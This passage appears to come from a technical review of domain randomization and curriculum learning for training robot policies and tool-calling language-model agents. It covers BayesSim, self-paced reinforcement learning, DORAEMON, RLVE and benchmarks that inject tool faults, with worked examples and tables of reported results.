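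Curtis and colleagues measured the share of all possible conditions under which a policy reached a set score. GoFlow matched or beat OpenAI's ADR and the other methods on every task. The team had deliberately chosen wide ranges with many infeasible conditions, where a flexible density should help most. GoFlow's training was sometimes unstable, so its results varied more between runs.

### Fitting the conditions to real observations

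None of these samplers uses measurements from the real world. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, worked backward from observations to the simulator settings that could have produced them. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw many settings ξ from a starting range, run the simulator with each, and summarize each rollout as a short list of statistics x.
2. Train a neural network q(ξ | x) on these pairs, so that it estimates the settings from the statistics. Its output is a mixture of bell curves, which can represent several competing explanations.
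3. Record the real system and compute the same statistics, x_real. The network then gives the posterior, the distribution of settings that remain plausible after the observation: p(ξ | x_real) ∝ [p(ξ)/p̃(ξ)] q(ξ | x_real). Here p̃ is the distribution that supplied the simulations and p is the belief before the observation. If they are equal, the network's output is the posterior.
4. Train the policy under conditions drawn from the posterior.

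Ramos and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole of unknown length and mass. The posterior over length and mass had more than one peak, because a long, light pole can move much like a short, heavy one. A policy trained on the posterior balanced the pole more reliably than one trained on the full uniform range, especially at the true length and mass.

The benefit depended on whether the robot could correct its mistakes. When a simulated arm pushed an object across a table, the uniform range worked very well, because the arm could push again. When the arm had one chance to slide a puck to a distant target, uniform training did poorly at every level of friction, because no single force works for all levels. The true friction was roughly ten times as likely under BayesSim's distribution as under the uniform range, and the policy trained on that distribution scored higher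 near the true value.

The "real" observations in these experiments came from the same simulator with its settings hidden, so the simulator was accurate by construction. In *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation*, Kamaras and Ramamoorthy (2025) applied BayesSim to a real robot arm that handled flexible, rope-like objects. They recorded one real rollout with each object, used it to infer the object's length and stiffness, and trained a policy for that object in simulation. The inferred values reflected fine differences between the objects, and so did the policies' behavior on the real arm.

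BayesSim still depends on its starting range. Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*, show that if the true value lies outside the range, probability concentrates at the nearest boundary and the method assigns high confidence to a wrong value. When they set ranges that excluded the true values of two of the four rates in a predator-prey simulation, the estimates of the other two also got worse, although their ranges included the true values. Very wide ranges did not reliably help, because more of the simulations failed.

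They propose using the pile-up as a signal, and one of their rules, EDGE, extends the range wherever probability collects near a boundary. The boundary and the density then both move. The boundary moves because the data indicate values beyond it, whereas in ADR it moves because the agent succeeded.

| | ADR | Active Domain Randomization | BayesSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What moves** | The boundaries | The density within a fixed range | The density within a fixed range |
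| **Signal** | Score at the boundary | How different a rollout looks from the reference | Match with observed behavior |
| **What it needs** | Score thresholds | A reference environment and sensible outer limits | Recordings from the target system and a realistic simulator |
| **Real-world data** | None | None | Required |

A few measurements of the target system can improve a policy more than training on a wide range of conditions. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a pendulum of unknown mass and length. With no measurements, the average return was −771, and training on a wide range that included the true values raised it only to −749. Ten measured rollouts raised it to −344, close to the best result of −337. Once they had any measurements, widening the range around the estimate never helped. However, their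 simulator had the right equations and only two unknown numbers, and they expect wide ranges to be more useful when the simulator leaves out real effects.

It can also be impossible to identify the right settings. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that if several settings produce the same rollout, no amount of that data can separate them. BayesSim's posterior at least shows the ambiguity, though a policy may not need that much detail. In *A User's Guide to Calibrating Robotics Simulators*, Mehta, Handa and colleagues (2020), a team that included two of BayesSim's inventors, compared several ways of fitting simulators. They found that an accurate posterior was not critical to how well the policies performed, and that a modest set of particles was enough. They also describe a version of Active Domain Randomization that fits the simulator to data by reversing the sign of the discriminator's reward.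 The particles then move toward settings whose rollouts the discriminator cannot tell from the recorded ones.

### Would a discriminator find useful tool faults?

For an agent that calls tools, the obvious reference environment is one with no injected faults. The discriminator would compare clean rollouts with faulty ones and reward the sampler for faults that make a visible difference. Judging from how the reward works, this could go badly wrong, but Mehta and colleagues tested the method only on physical control tasks.

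An explicit fault leaves an error message in the rollout. If clean rollouts never contain "HTTP error 502", the discriminator can identify the fault from that text alone. Suppose it is 99% sure about a call that returns an error and 50% sure about a normal one. In a rollout of seven calls with one error, D is 0.57 and the reward is −0.56. If all seven calls fail, D is 0.99 and the reward is −0.01. The sampler would get a higher reward by raising the fault rate, whether or not the agent could still finish the task. The repulsion between particles would preserve some variety, but it didn't stop them from concentrating in the impossible lander settings.

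The reward also would not fall as the agent improved. A robot arm that has learned to handle a slippery puck moves much as it does with a normal one, but an error message stays in the rollout however well the agent recovers. Hiding the tools' replies from the discriminator would only partly help, because clean rollouts rarely contain even correct retries.

By contrast, the discriminator would give the sampler little reward for silent faults, because a plausible but wrong stock count looks much like a correct one. Kraishan found that agents notice such values much less often than they notice errors, which suggests that agents need more practice with these values. The sampler could therefore end up favoring the faults that agents already notice.

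A better signal might be the difference between the agent's success rates on the same task with and without the fault. It would include silent faults that lead to wrong answers but not harmless error messages. It would also fall as the agent learned to recover. But like the lost-time reward, it would be highest when the fault made the task impossible, so the trainer would still need to check separately that the task could be solved.

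BayesSim would have different problems with tools. Operators can count explicit errors and slow replies in their logs, so they don't need to train a network to infer them. Silent faults look normal in the logs, so a distribution fitted to those logs would tend to omit them, along with any failure that had not yet happened.

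## What does self-paced reinforcement learning do differently?

In self-paced reinforcement learning, the trainer specifies a target distribution of tasks, and the training distribution moves toward it as quickly as the agent's performance allows. BayesSim also gives the trainer a description of the conditions the agent will meet, but the agent trains on all of them from the start, even those it can't yet handle. ADR increases the difficulty as the agent's skill grows, but it has no target distribution.

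### The optimization problem

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this as a trade-off. Let p be the training distribution over conditions ξ, p_old the previous training distribution and p* the target. After each round of training, the method chooses the p that will

maximize E_p[J(θ, ξ)] − w·D(p ‖ p*), subject to D(p ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

The first term favors conditions where the agent already earns a high return. The second, weighted by w, pulls p toward the target, and ε limits the size of each step.

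D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D(p ‖ p*) is the average, over conditions drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each condition is under p than under p*. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when p often produces conditions that are rare under p*. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value.

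The weight w was awkward to set. If it is too small, the agent wastes time on easy tasks, and if it is too large, the tasks outrun the agent. Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a minimum level of performance, V_min:

minimize D(p ‖ p*), subject to E_p[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ V_min and D(p ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

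The first constraint holds the distribution fixed if the agent's average return falls below V_min, until the agent recovers, whereas ADR would eventually narrow its range. The two versions reached similar final rewards, but the second often reached them sooner. In one navigation task, the second version needed 59 rounds to reach a set score, compared with 134 for the first.

Each round has four steps:

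1. Draw conditions from p_old, run the agent and train it on the rollouts with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. Estimate the agent's expected return under each of those conditions.
3. Predict the average return under a candidate distribution by multiplying each estimate by p(ξ)/p_old(ξ), which gives more weight to conditions that the candidate would produce more often.
4. Choose the candidate closest to the target that satisfies both constraints.

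The reweighting in step 3 doesn't need separate tests like the ones ADR runs at its boundaries. But it becomes unreliable for conditions that were rare in the last round, which is one reason to limit how far the distribution moves in each update.

The clearest gains came in a simulated task where a sliding point had to pass through a narrow gate on a frictionless floor. An agent trained on that gate alone averaged a reward of 2.46. With self-paced training, which began with wide gates in various positions, it averaged 9.35. Another method, ALP-GMM, which picks tasks where the agent's score is changing fastest, averaged 2.34. When the team fixed the friction and varied only the gate, ALP-GMM rose to 5.24 while self-paced training stayed about the same, at 9.02. Klink and colleagues suspected that methods without a target spread training over the whole space of tasks, so each added setting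 leaves fewer training tasks near the target. The advantage was smaller when the target itself was broad. For a robot arm that had to catch balls thrown to many places, the score was 53.9 with self-paced training and 46.5 without it.

### A worked example with fault rates

Suppose a trainer expects deployed tools to fail on 5% of calls. The target distribution of fault rates is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation σ of 0.25 percentage points. Training starts with the same curve centered on 0.5%, and each rollout draws its own fault rate from the current curve. This example keeps σ fixed, although the full method can change it too.

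For two Gaussians with the same σ and means m₁ and m₂, the KL divergence is (m₁ − m₂)²/(2σ²). *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) derives that the step limit ε therefore lets the mean move by at most σ√(2ε) per round. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.08, that is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 percentage points. The mean starts 4.5 percentage points from the target, so the divergence starts at 4.5²/(2 × 0.25²) = 162, and reaching the target takes at least 45 rounds.

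Suppose we now add the gate, with V_min set at an 80% success rate. The task needs seven calls, and the agent always succeeds when no call fails. At first the agent cannot recover from any fault, so its success rate is (1 − f)⁷ at fault rate f. This is 97% at the starting mean and 70% at the target. After 26 full steps the mean reaches 3.1%, where the success rate is just above 80%, and the distribution almost stops moving.

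Training continues there. Once the agent has learned to recover from half of all faults, its success rate at a 5% fault rate is (1 − 0.025)⁷, or 84%. The gate now allows the mean to reach 5%, which takes 19 more rounds. The mean then stays at 5% however good the agent becomes. About 70% of rollouts at that rate contain no fault, so the agent still gets plenty of practice with working tools.

### DORAEMON: the widest distribution the agent can handle

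Often nobody can name a target. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, adapted the self-paced approach to this case. Their method, DORAEMON, chooses the distribution that will

maximize H(p), subject to P(success) ≥ α and D(p ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

Here H(p) = −E_p[log p(ξ)] is the entropy of the training distribution, which is larger when the conditions are more varied. For uniform ranges, it equals the ADR entropy times the number of settings. The trainer defines success and chooses the minimum success rate α.

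The two problems are closely related. If the target is uniform over a fixed outer range, D(p ‖ p*) equals a constant minus H(p), so moving toward the target is the same as maximizing entropy. One practical difference is that Klink and colleagues usually told the agent which conditions it was in, while DORAEMON's agent has to infer them from its last few observations and actions. A language-model agent similarly has to infer how unreliable its tools are from the replies it receives.

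If the success rate falls below α, DORAEMON tries to recover by searching for a nearby distribution with a higher predicted success rate, even if that distribution is less varied.

Tiboni and colleagues set α at 50%. On a simulated hopping robot, a minimum of 90% kept the distribution narrower, and the resulting policy coped with fewer conditions overall. But a low minimum lets in some impossible conditions. In a demonstration with a cart on a slope, the distribution spread to slopes too steep for the cart's motor, but the policy still learned to balance on every slope where balancing was physically possible.

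In the main test, a robot arm had to push a box to within 3 centimeters of a goal without knowing the box's center of mass. The team randomized 17 settings and trained ten policies with each method. LSDR, one of the comparison methods, adjusts a Gaussian to achieve good average performance over a reference range.

| Method | Success in simulation | Successes on the real arm (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
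| No randomization | 15.1% | 4 |
| Fixed, full range | 0.02% | 0 |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 14 |
| ADR | 30.5% | 8 |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 18 |

Fixed randomization failed almost completely, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that new policies learn slowly on wide ranges. DORAEMON also did better than ADR on all six other simulated tasks. Tiboni and colleagues blame ADR's use of data, since each boundary test can move only one end of one range, while DORAEMON uses every rollout to adjust all the settings at once.

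The simulated score somewhat favors DORAEMON because it measures success over the whole outer range, which DORAEMON is designed to cover. On the real arm, which is a fairer test, DORAEMON's lead over ADR is substantial, but its lead of four rollouts over LSDR could easily be due to chance. ADR might also have caught up with more training, since OpenAI's best results took months.

On the pushing task, performance dropped sharply as the distribution widened toward its maximum entropy. The best policy came from an earlier stage, when the distribution was narrower, and the team had saved it only because they kept testing policies over the full range during training.

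### Stopping at the target or continuing to widen

ADR has no destination, so it keeps widening for as long as the agent copes. In the fault-rate example, suppose ADR starts from a fault rate of zero and raises its upper boundary whenever the agent succeeds in at least 80% of boundary tests. The two methods stay close while the agent is weak and separate as it improves:

| Share of faults the agent recovers from | Self-paced mean | ADR upper boundary |
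|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Half | 5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% |

By the last row, only about one in six of ADR's ordinary rollouts has a fault rate of 5% or less. If deployed tools fail on 5% of calls, ADR spends most of its training on conditions the agent will rarely meet, and the agent may learn to be more cautious than necessary. But if the tools sometimes fail on 20% of calls, only the ADR agent has practiced for that.

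A target is therefore better when the operator has reliable failure statistics for the tools the agent will use. Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment supports this, since a few measurements improved the policy far more than a wide range did. The conditions that BayesSim infers from recordings could also serve as a target for the agent to approach gradually.

Breadth is the better choice when the deployment is unknown, such as when a developer releases a general-purpose agent that customers will connect to their own tools. It is also safer when the statistics are incomplete, because any silent faults missing from the logs will also be missing from the target.

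A trainer with rough statistics can compromise by giving the target a larger spread. In the example, a target from 0 to 15% would still stop the widening, but it would allow for error in the 5% estimate.

### Known failures and proposed repairs

The Gaussian in the example moved smoothly from 0.5% to 5%, but distributions with other shapes can jump, as Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose training starts with fault rates spread evenly from 0 to 1% and the target is spread evenly from 4 to 5%. Under the KL divergence, probability falls in the first range and rises in the second, while rates of 2 or 3% hardly ever occur. This happens because the divergence compares how likely each rate is under the two distributions and ignores how far apart the rates are.

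The fix is to use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With this distance, the distribution halfway between the two ranges runs from 2 to 3%. Huang and colleagues' method GRADIENT, from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), follows this path and uses the agent's performance only to decide how fast to move along it.

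A second weakness is that the performance gate checks an average. An agent can average 80% by always succeeding in the four-fifths of its rollouts where the tools work and always failing in the rest, where the faults make the task impossible. Under GRPO, it would learn almost nothing from either kind of rollout. DORAEMON's minimum success rate is also an average. Klink and colleagues' CURROT method instead requires the agent to perform well enough under every condition in the distribution. CURROT can also avoid impossible tasks, whereas GRADIENT follows a path that is fixed in advance and may include them.

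These changes mattered on a benchmark in which a two-legged walker crosses obstacles. In earlier tests on this benchmark, the original self-paced method had often done worse than choosing tasks at random. CURROT had the highest average score in both scenarios Klink and colleagues tried, one with mostly impossible obstacle courses and one with mostly trivial ones.

CURROT pushes the task distribution to the edge of the agent's ability, where it can collapse to a single task. In a maze experiment, the team tried treating two tasks as similar if an ideal agent would earn similar rewards on them. The distribution collapsed, and the trained agent earned nothing on the target tasks. When the team required the distribution to keep a minimum entropy, the average return rose to 0.45.

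The original method can also fail when the target distribution has two peaks, because a single Gaussian cannot represent both. Tool faults would produce such a target if tools failed on 1% of calls on most days and on 30% during an outage. When Klink and colleagues gave the method a two-peaked target in the gate task, it matched only one peak. CURROT and GRADIENT, which represent the distribution as a collection of sample points, covered both.

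Other fixes change the calculation itself. Sahraei Ardakani and Song replaced the numerical solver, which they say is unstable and takes a lot of computation, with direct formulas for the Gaussian's mean and spread. With the formulas, success at catching balls rose from 21% to 31%, compared with 7% for training directly on the target. On a lunar-landing task, all three methods succeeded 88 to 90% of the time.

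DORAEMON usually kept the success rate above the minimum, but Tiboni and colleagues found that policies sometimes forgot how to handle earlier conditions while the distribution shifted back to easier ones. They suggest limiting how far the policy can drift from the best one found so far, but did not test this.

The choice of distance may be the hardest problem to fix. In the maze, the agent had to walk around a long wall. Its average return was 0.62 when CURROT measured the distance between goals along the shortest walkable path. With straight-line distance, the return was zero, because goals on opposite sides of the wall counted as close despite the long walk between them. Percentage points are a reasonable distance between fault rates, but a trainer who wanted to include different kinds of fault would have to invent a distance between them.

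## Does a rising difficulty range help language models learn?

RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), first released in November 2025, is a close counterpart of ADR for training language models. It raises the difficulty of reasoning problems as the model improves. In its experiments, the model stopped learning from narrow fixed ranges of difficulty, and much of the training on wide fixed ranges was wasted. A rising range avoided both problems. There is less evidence from agents that call tools, and none of it comes from testing the performance gate on its own.

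### How RLVE raises the difficulty

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 programs, called environments. Each one generates unlimited problems of a single type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and scores the answers. The model must solve the problems by reasoning, without running code. A whole number d, starting at 0, sets the difficulty level. In the sorting environment, a list has about 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is 3 at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20.

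Each environment has its own range of levels, from ℓ to h. Both start at 0, and training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a level at random between ℓ and h, generate a problem at that level and have the model attempt it 16 times.
2. If the problem came from the top level h, add its rollouts to a running count of attempts and successes.
3. When the count reaches 128 attempts, work out the accuracy. If it is at least 90%, raise h by one. Reset the count whatever the result.
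4. If the range now covers more than four levels, drop the lowest.

A model might progress like this:

| Check | Range before | Correct at top level (of 128) | Accuracy | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0 | 122 | 95% | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 109 | 85% | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 118 | 92% | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 120 | 94% | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | 0 to 3 | 116 | 91% | 1 to 4 |
| 6 | 1 to 4 | 38 | 30% | 1 to 4 |

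The rule differs from ADR in two ways. First, it never moves the boundary back. ADR would have done so after the sixth check, but RLVE has no lower threshold, so a lucky score can leave the range too high. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), accordingly classes the method as "forward difficulty evolution".

Second, RLVE discards easy levels, whereas ADR's ranges still include the conditions it started from. Easy levels soon stop providing a learning signal because at 99% accuracy, all 16 attempts succeed on about 85% of problems, compared with 19% at 90% accuracy.

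Discarding easy levels is safer because Zeng and colleagues required harder problems in every environment to contain the easier ones. Anyone who can sort a list of eleven numbers can sort ten, by adding a number smaller than all the others and removing it afterward, and anyone who can integrate f + 1 can integrate f. A model that practices only the harder problems therefore still uses the easier skill. It is much less clear that tool faults satisfy this condition.

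A later method, *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), lets the difficulty fall as well as rise. After every training step, it changes the difficulty in proportion to the model's accuracy minus a target. With a target of 50%, an accuracy of 70% would raise the difficulty and an accuracy of 30% would lower it by the same amount. The difficulty can be fractional. At 2.3, for example, three problems in ten come from level 3 and the rest from level 2. When an environment's difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, SCALER swaps in another environment and may return to the first one later. RLVE would keep drawing problems from an environment where the model was stuck.

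### Rising ranges against fixed ones

Zeng and colleagues compared RLVE with three fixed difficulty ranges (levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base in separate runs on sorting and multiplication. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards any problem on which all the rollouts earn the same reward and draws more problems to fill the batch. The share of problems DAPO keeps shows how much of the model's work is useful. To fill a batch of 128, the model has to attempt about 160 problems if DAPO keeps 80% of them, but 640 if it keeps only 20%.

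With the range 0 to 1, the useful share eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered everything in the range, and it stopped learning. With the wider ranges, the share stayed above zero but well below RLVE's, because many problems were too easy or too hard.

The widest range was easy to beat because about a sixth of its sorting problems were impossible. By the sorting formula, lists above level 83 contain more than 8,192 numbers, but the model's answers could be at most 8,192 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The range 0 to 20 was much harder to beat, since the test on the training task used levels 0 to 19. RLVE matched or beat it on that test without advance knowledge of the levels. For a single task, the main benefits of a rising range are that nobody has to find the right range and that the model wastes fewer attempts.

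Finding the right difficulty range by hand gets harder with many tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, with a separate rising range for each environment. After 400 steps, the top difficulty level varied from 0 to 12 across environments. All four models did worse when trained with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment, which included every level RLVE had reached.

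This is good evidence against using one range for every task. It is weaker evidence against fixed ranges in general, because 0 to 20 was far too wide for many environments. At least 8 of its 21 levels were harder than any RLVE had reached, and that number rose to 20 in an environment where RLVE was still at level 0. A fixed range fitted to each environment would have been a stronger baseline. The final evaluation may also have favored RLVE slightly, because it used 50 unfamiliar environments at levels 0 to 4, and RLVE starts every environment at level 0.

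### What the benchmark gain measures

The best-known RLVE result comes from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training. Zeng and colleagues trained it for about 1,100 more GPU-hours on all 400 environments, and its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Another team had continued the model's original training for 3,600 GPU-hours and gained 0.49 points.

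The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rising range, because the problems differed too. One model trained on 400 new kinds of problem, while the other trained further on a dataset it had largely exhausted. New kinds of problem help on their own. When Zeng and colleagues increased the number of environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256, always with rising ranges, accuracy on unfamiliar environments improved at each step. To isolate the effect of the rising range, they would have had to train the same model on the same 400 environments with fixed ranges and test it on the same benchmarks.

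In a second comparison, which started from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, RLVE did about 2 points better than training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems. The training setup was identical, but the problems were again different, so this comparison has the same limitation as the first.

### Is it the order that helps?

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, offer a cleaner test because all the methods they compared used the same problem generators. They also dropped the assumption that levels have a known order. In their dice task, the model computes the exact probability of an outcome, and each level is a combination of settings such as the number of dice and the number of faces.

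Their method keeps a pool of levels and scores each problem by its regret, which is zero if every rollout fails and otherwise one minus the success rate. With eight rollouts, one success gives a regret of 0.875, seven give 0.125, and zero or eight give zero. The score therefore favors problems the model can only just solve, whereas Raparthy and colleagues' sampler gave the highest reward to impossible conditions. The trainer samples more often from levels with high average regret and makes new levels by changing one setting of an existing one.

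After 500 training steps on the dice task, accuracy was 71.8% with this method, 33.3% with the best of the other methods, and 23.4% with domain randomization over the original spread of levels. Most of the gain came from moving beyond the starting pool. When Faro and colleagues stopped changing existing levels but still added random new ones, accuracy fell to 33.5%. When they kept the changes but ignored regret and added no random levels, accuracy was 47.1%.

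The gains were smaller in shorter runs. After 200 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the new method scored 50.9% and domain randomization came second with 44.7%. On the dice task, the other methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, so an adaptive range may help most in long training runs.

Ordering problems by difficulty may not be enough by itself to improve learning. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, either from easy to hard or in random order. Both orders covered the same difficulty levels and used the same number of updates, and neither was consistently better. In one test, a small Llama model was trained on problems with one to five steps and tested on problems with eleven or more. It solved 3% before training, 28% after easy-to-hard training and 27% after random-order training.

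These results are compatible with RLVE's. Mordig and colleagues set their schedules in advance, and their random order included easy problems from the start, so the model could always learn from some of them. RLVE and *Frontier Learning* instead change which problems the model sees. The most likely explanation is that a rising range helps by replacing problems that no longer teach the model anything, and that order matters little when the whole range is already useful. Mordig and colleagues add that an easy-to-hard order might speed up learning without changing the final score. In OpenAI's simulation, training was also faster with ADR than with fixed ranges.

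### Rising difficulty for agents that call tools

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, applied a performance gate to tool use. In their system, TRUSTEE, a language model with 8 billion parameters invents the tasks, plays the user, makes up the tools' replies and grades the agent. A single difficulty number, from 1 to 100, controls several things at once:

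- how many tools are available and how many calls the task should need
- how long the conversation should be
- how vague the agent's standing instructions are
- how expert the user is and how clear the first request is
- how many criteria the grader applies

The number doesn't affect how often tools fail. The grader gives each rollout −1, 0 or 1. The difficulty rises by 3 if a batch averages above 0.5 and falls by 3 if it averages below 0. For about half the tasks, the trainer draws most of the settings at random from those allowed so far, so the agent doesn't always meet the same combination.

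Training an agent this way raised its score on multi-turn tool-calling tasks from 39.9% to 46.4%. When Tang and colleagues fixed the difficulty at its maximum from the start, the score reached only 41.5%. This supports starting with easier tasks, but it doesn't show whether the gate helped. The difficulty reached its maximum about halfway through training, and a simple schedule that raised it at the same speed, or a fixed mixture of easy and hard tasks, might have worked just as well.

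The five-point gap may also be partly chance. When the team fixed only the tool settings at their hardest and let the rest rise, the score dropped to 27.4%, which is lower than when everything was hard from the start. That is odd, and it may be because results vary a lot between training runs.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, used a curriculum of four stages, which they call Environment Tuning:

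1. The agent earns rewards for correctly formatted tool calls.
2. It works on basic tasks, with partial credit and helpful error messages. For example, a failed flight search returns "Invalid airport code" where the ordinary message is "No available route".
3. Harder tasks join the mix. Some lack information the agent needs, some lack a necessary tool, and some bury the relevant facts in long text.
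4. The helpful error messages disappear.

The tasks with a missing tool come closest to a persistent, explicit fault, although the curriculum doesn't vary how often tools fail. The agent moves to the next stage when its score on separate validation tasks stops improving and training is stable. Unlike ADR's gate, this rule would also advance an agent stuck at a low score.

With 400 training tasks, the curriculum raised the multi-turn score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.0% to 36.9%, while training on all the tasks from the start reached 17.4%. The curriculum's score was 15.5% after the first stage, slightly below the result of training on all the tasks at once, and then rose to 25.8%, 32.0% and 36.9% over the next three stages.

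Because the stages change the rewards, the tasks and the error messages, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the order of the stages. Lu and colleagues tested two of these changes separately. Helpful error messages added more than 20 percentage points on tasks with missing information or missing tools, and without partial credit the agent scored close to zero on those tasks. They didn't compare their rule for changing stages with a fixed schedule.

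## Can tool failures be ordered from mild to severe?

A performance gate can raise the difficulty of tool faults only if they are ordered by severity, which is how much a fault lowers the agent's chance of finishing the task, given the ways of recovering that remain. Faults obviously become more severe as the fault rate, the latency, the number of times in a row that a call fails, or the share of a response that is missing or wrong increases. There is no such scale for different kinds of fault, such as a timeout, a rejected password, renamed data fields (a schema change), or a stale value that was correct yesterday.

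### Settings with a natural order

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's success changes with the fault rate. Its software sits between an agent and its tools and injects faults into existing benchmarks. The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 402 customer-service tasks for an online shop. With no faults, the model completed about 64% of the tasks. It completed 53.2% at a fault rate of 5%, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. At least for this model, tasks therefore get harder as the fault rate rises, which is the ordering a gate needs.

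Longer runs of failures had a less consistent effect. Chen and colleagues kept the fault rate at 40% and let the same tool fail at most one, two or three times in a row, while also raising the limit on faults per rollout from three to five to seven. The model's success rate barely changed (23.9%, 21.6% and 21.9%), but a version with recovery training and written advice fell from 52.2% to 43.8% and then 41.8%. This is probably because an agent that gives up after one error never encounters the next, so longer runs are harder only for agents that retry. Early in training, the agent's scores would therefore be almost useless to a gate for judging this setting.

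### The same fault rate can be mild or severe

Suppose a task needs 20 calls and each has a 5% chance of failing. At least one call fails in 64% of rollouts (1 − 0.95²⁰). The number of those rollouts the agent can still complete depends on what happens when it retries.

If faults are independent and the agent may retry each failed call once, a fault remains only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. About 5% of 20-call rollouts then contain an unrecovered failure (1 − 0.9975²⁰). If faults persist, every retry fails too, and that share stays at 64%.

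| Chance that the retry also fails | Rollouts with an unrecovered failure |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent faults) | 5% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% (persistent faults) | 64% |

A persistent fault rate of 0.25% does as much harm here as an independent rate of 5%, and a persistent rate of 5% does as much harm as an independent rate of about 22%. A fault range of 0 to 10% is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the trainer also states how long the faults last. The trainer can also set a range for persistence, expressed as the chance that a retry fails.

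If every tool has a substitute that fails independently on 5% of calls, an agent that switches to the substitute after a persistent fault is back to about 5% unrecovered failures, compared with 64% for an agent that keeps retrying the original tool.

Latency has a natural order, but its effect can come in jumps. Suppose each call times out after 30 seconds and the whole task must finish within five minutes. Twenty calls that take 10 seconds each use 200 seconds, so the task finishes on time. At 16 seconds each they use 320 seconds, and the task misses its deadline although no call has timed out. At 31 seconds every call fails. Between these limits, a longer delay may not change anything the model reads. Scores on boundary tests would stay high until the delay crossed a limit, then drop sharply.

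Limits on the number of calls can likewise turn harmless faults into failures. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) scores recovery under explicit limits on steps, calls and retries. If an agent may make 25 calls on a task that needs 20, it can't finish once six calls have failed, even if it responds correctly to every fault. If faults are independent, this happens in about 0.1% of rollouts at a 5% fault rate and in 38% at a 20% rate.

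### Which kinds of fault are hardest?

Chen and colleagues injected nine kinds of fault. In the six explicit kinds, the tool does not run. In the three silent kinds, it runs normally, but the injector alters the data it returns. Each call had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per rollout.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed under each kind of fault. "Advice" is text in the agent's instructions that Chen and colleagues call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists how often rollouts recovered from each error with each tool, names substitute tools, and gives rules such as retrying at least once before doing anything else. The last column adds reinforcement learning on a curriculum of injected faults.

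| Fault | What the agent receives | No help | Advice | Advice and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | HTTP error 500, 502 or 503 | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed response | Garbled output | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Timeout | A message that the request took too long | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Authentication error | HTTP error 401 or 403 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Schema change | A complaint about an unknown or missing field | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
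| Rate limit | HTTP error 429 (too many requests) | 15.2 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Partial data (silent) | Important fields left empty | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Stale value (silent) | An old status, such as "pending" for a delivered order | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Factual error (silent) | Values that are wrong by 10 to 25% | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

Without help, the silent faults look mildest and server errors look worst. Advice changes the order. Malformed responses go from second hardest to easiest, probably because retrying, as the advice suggests, is the right way to handle them. Factual errors go from easiest to fourth hardest, and the agent does slightly worse on them with advice than without it. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, so the first order barely predicts the second. After training, all nine figures are within 7 points of each other, and differences that small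 could easily be due to chance.

The figures don't isolate one kind of fault, because the injector draws a new fault for each call and a rollout can contain several kinds. Silent faults also let the agent carry on, and it may finish correctly if it never needs the altered value.

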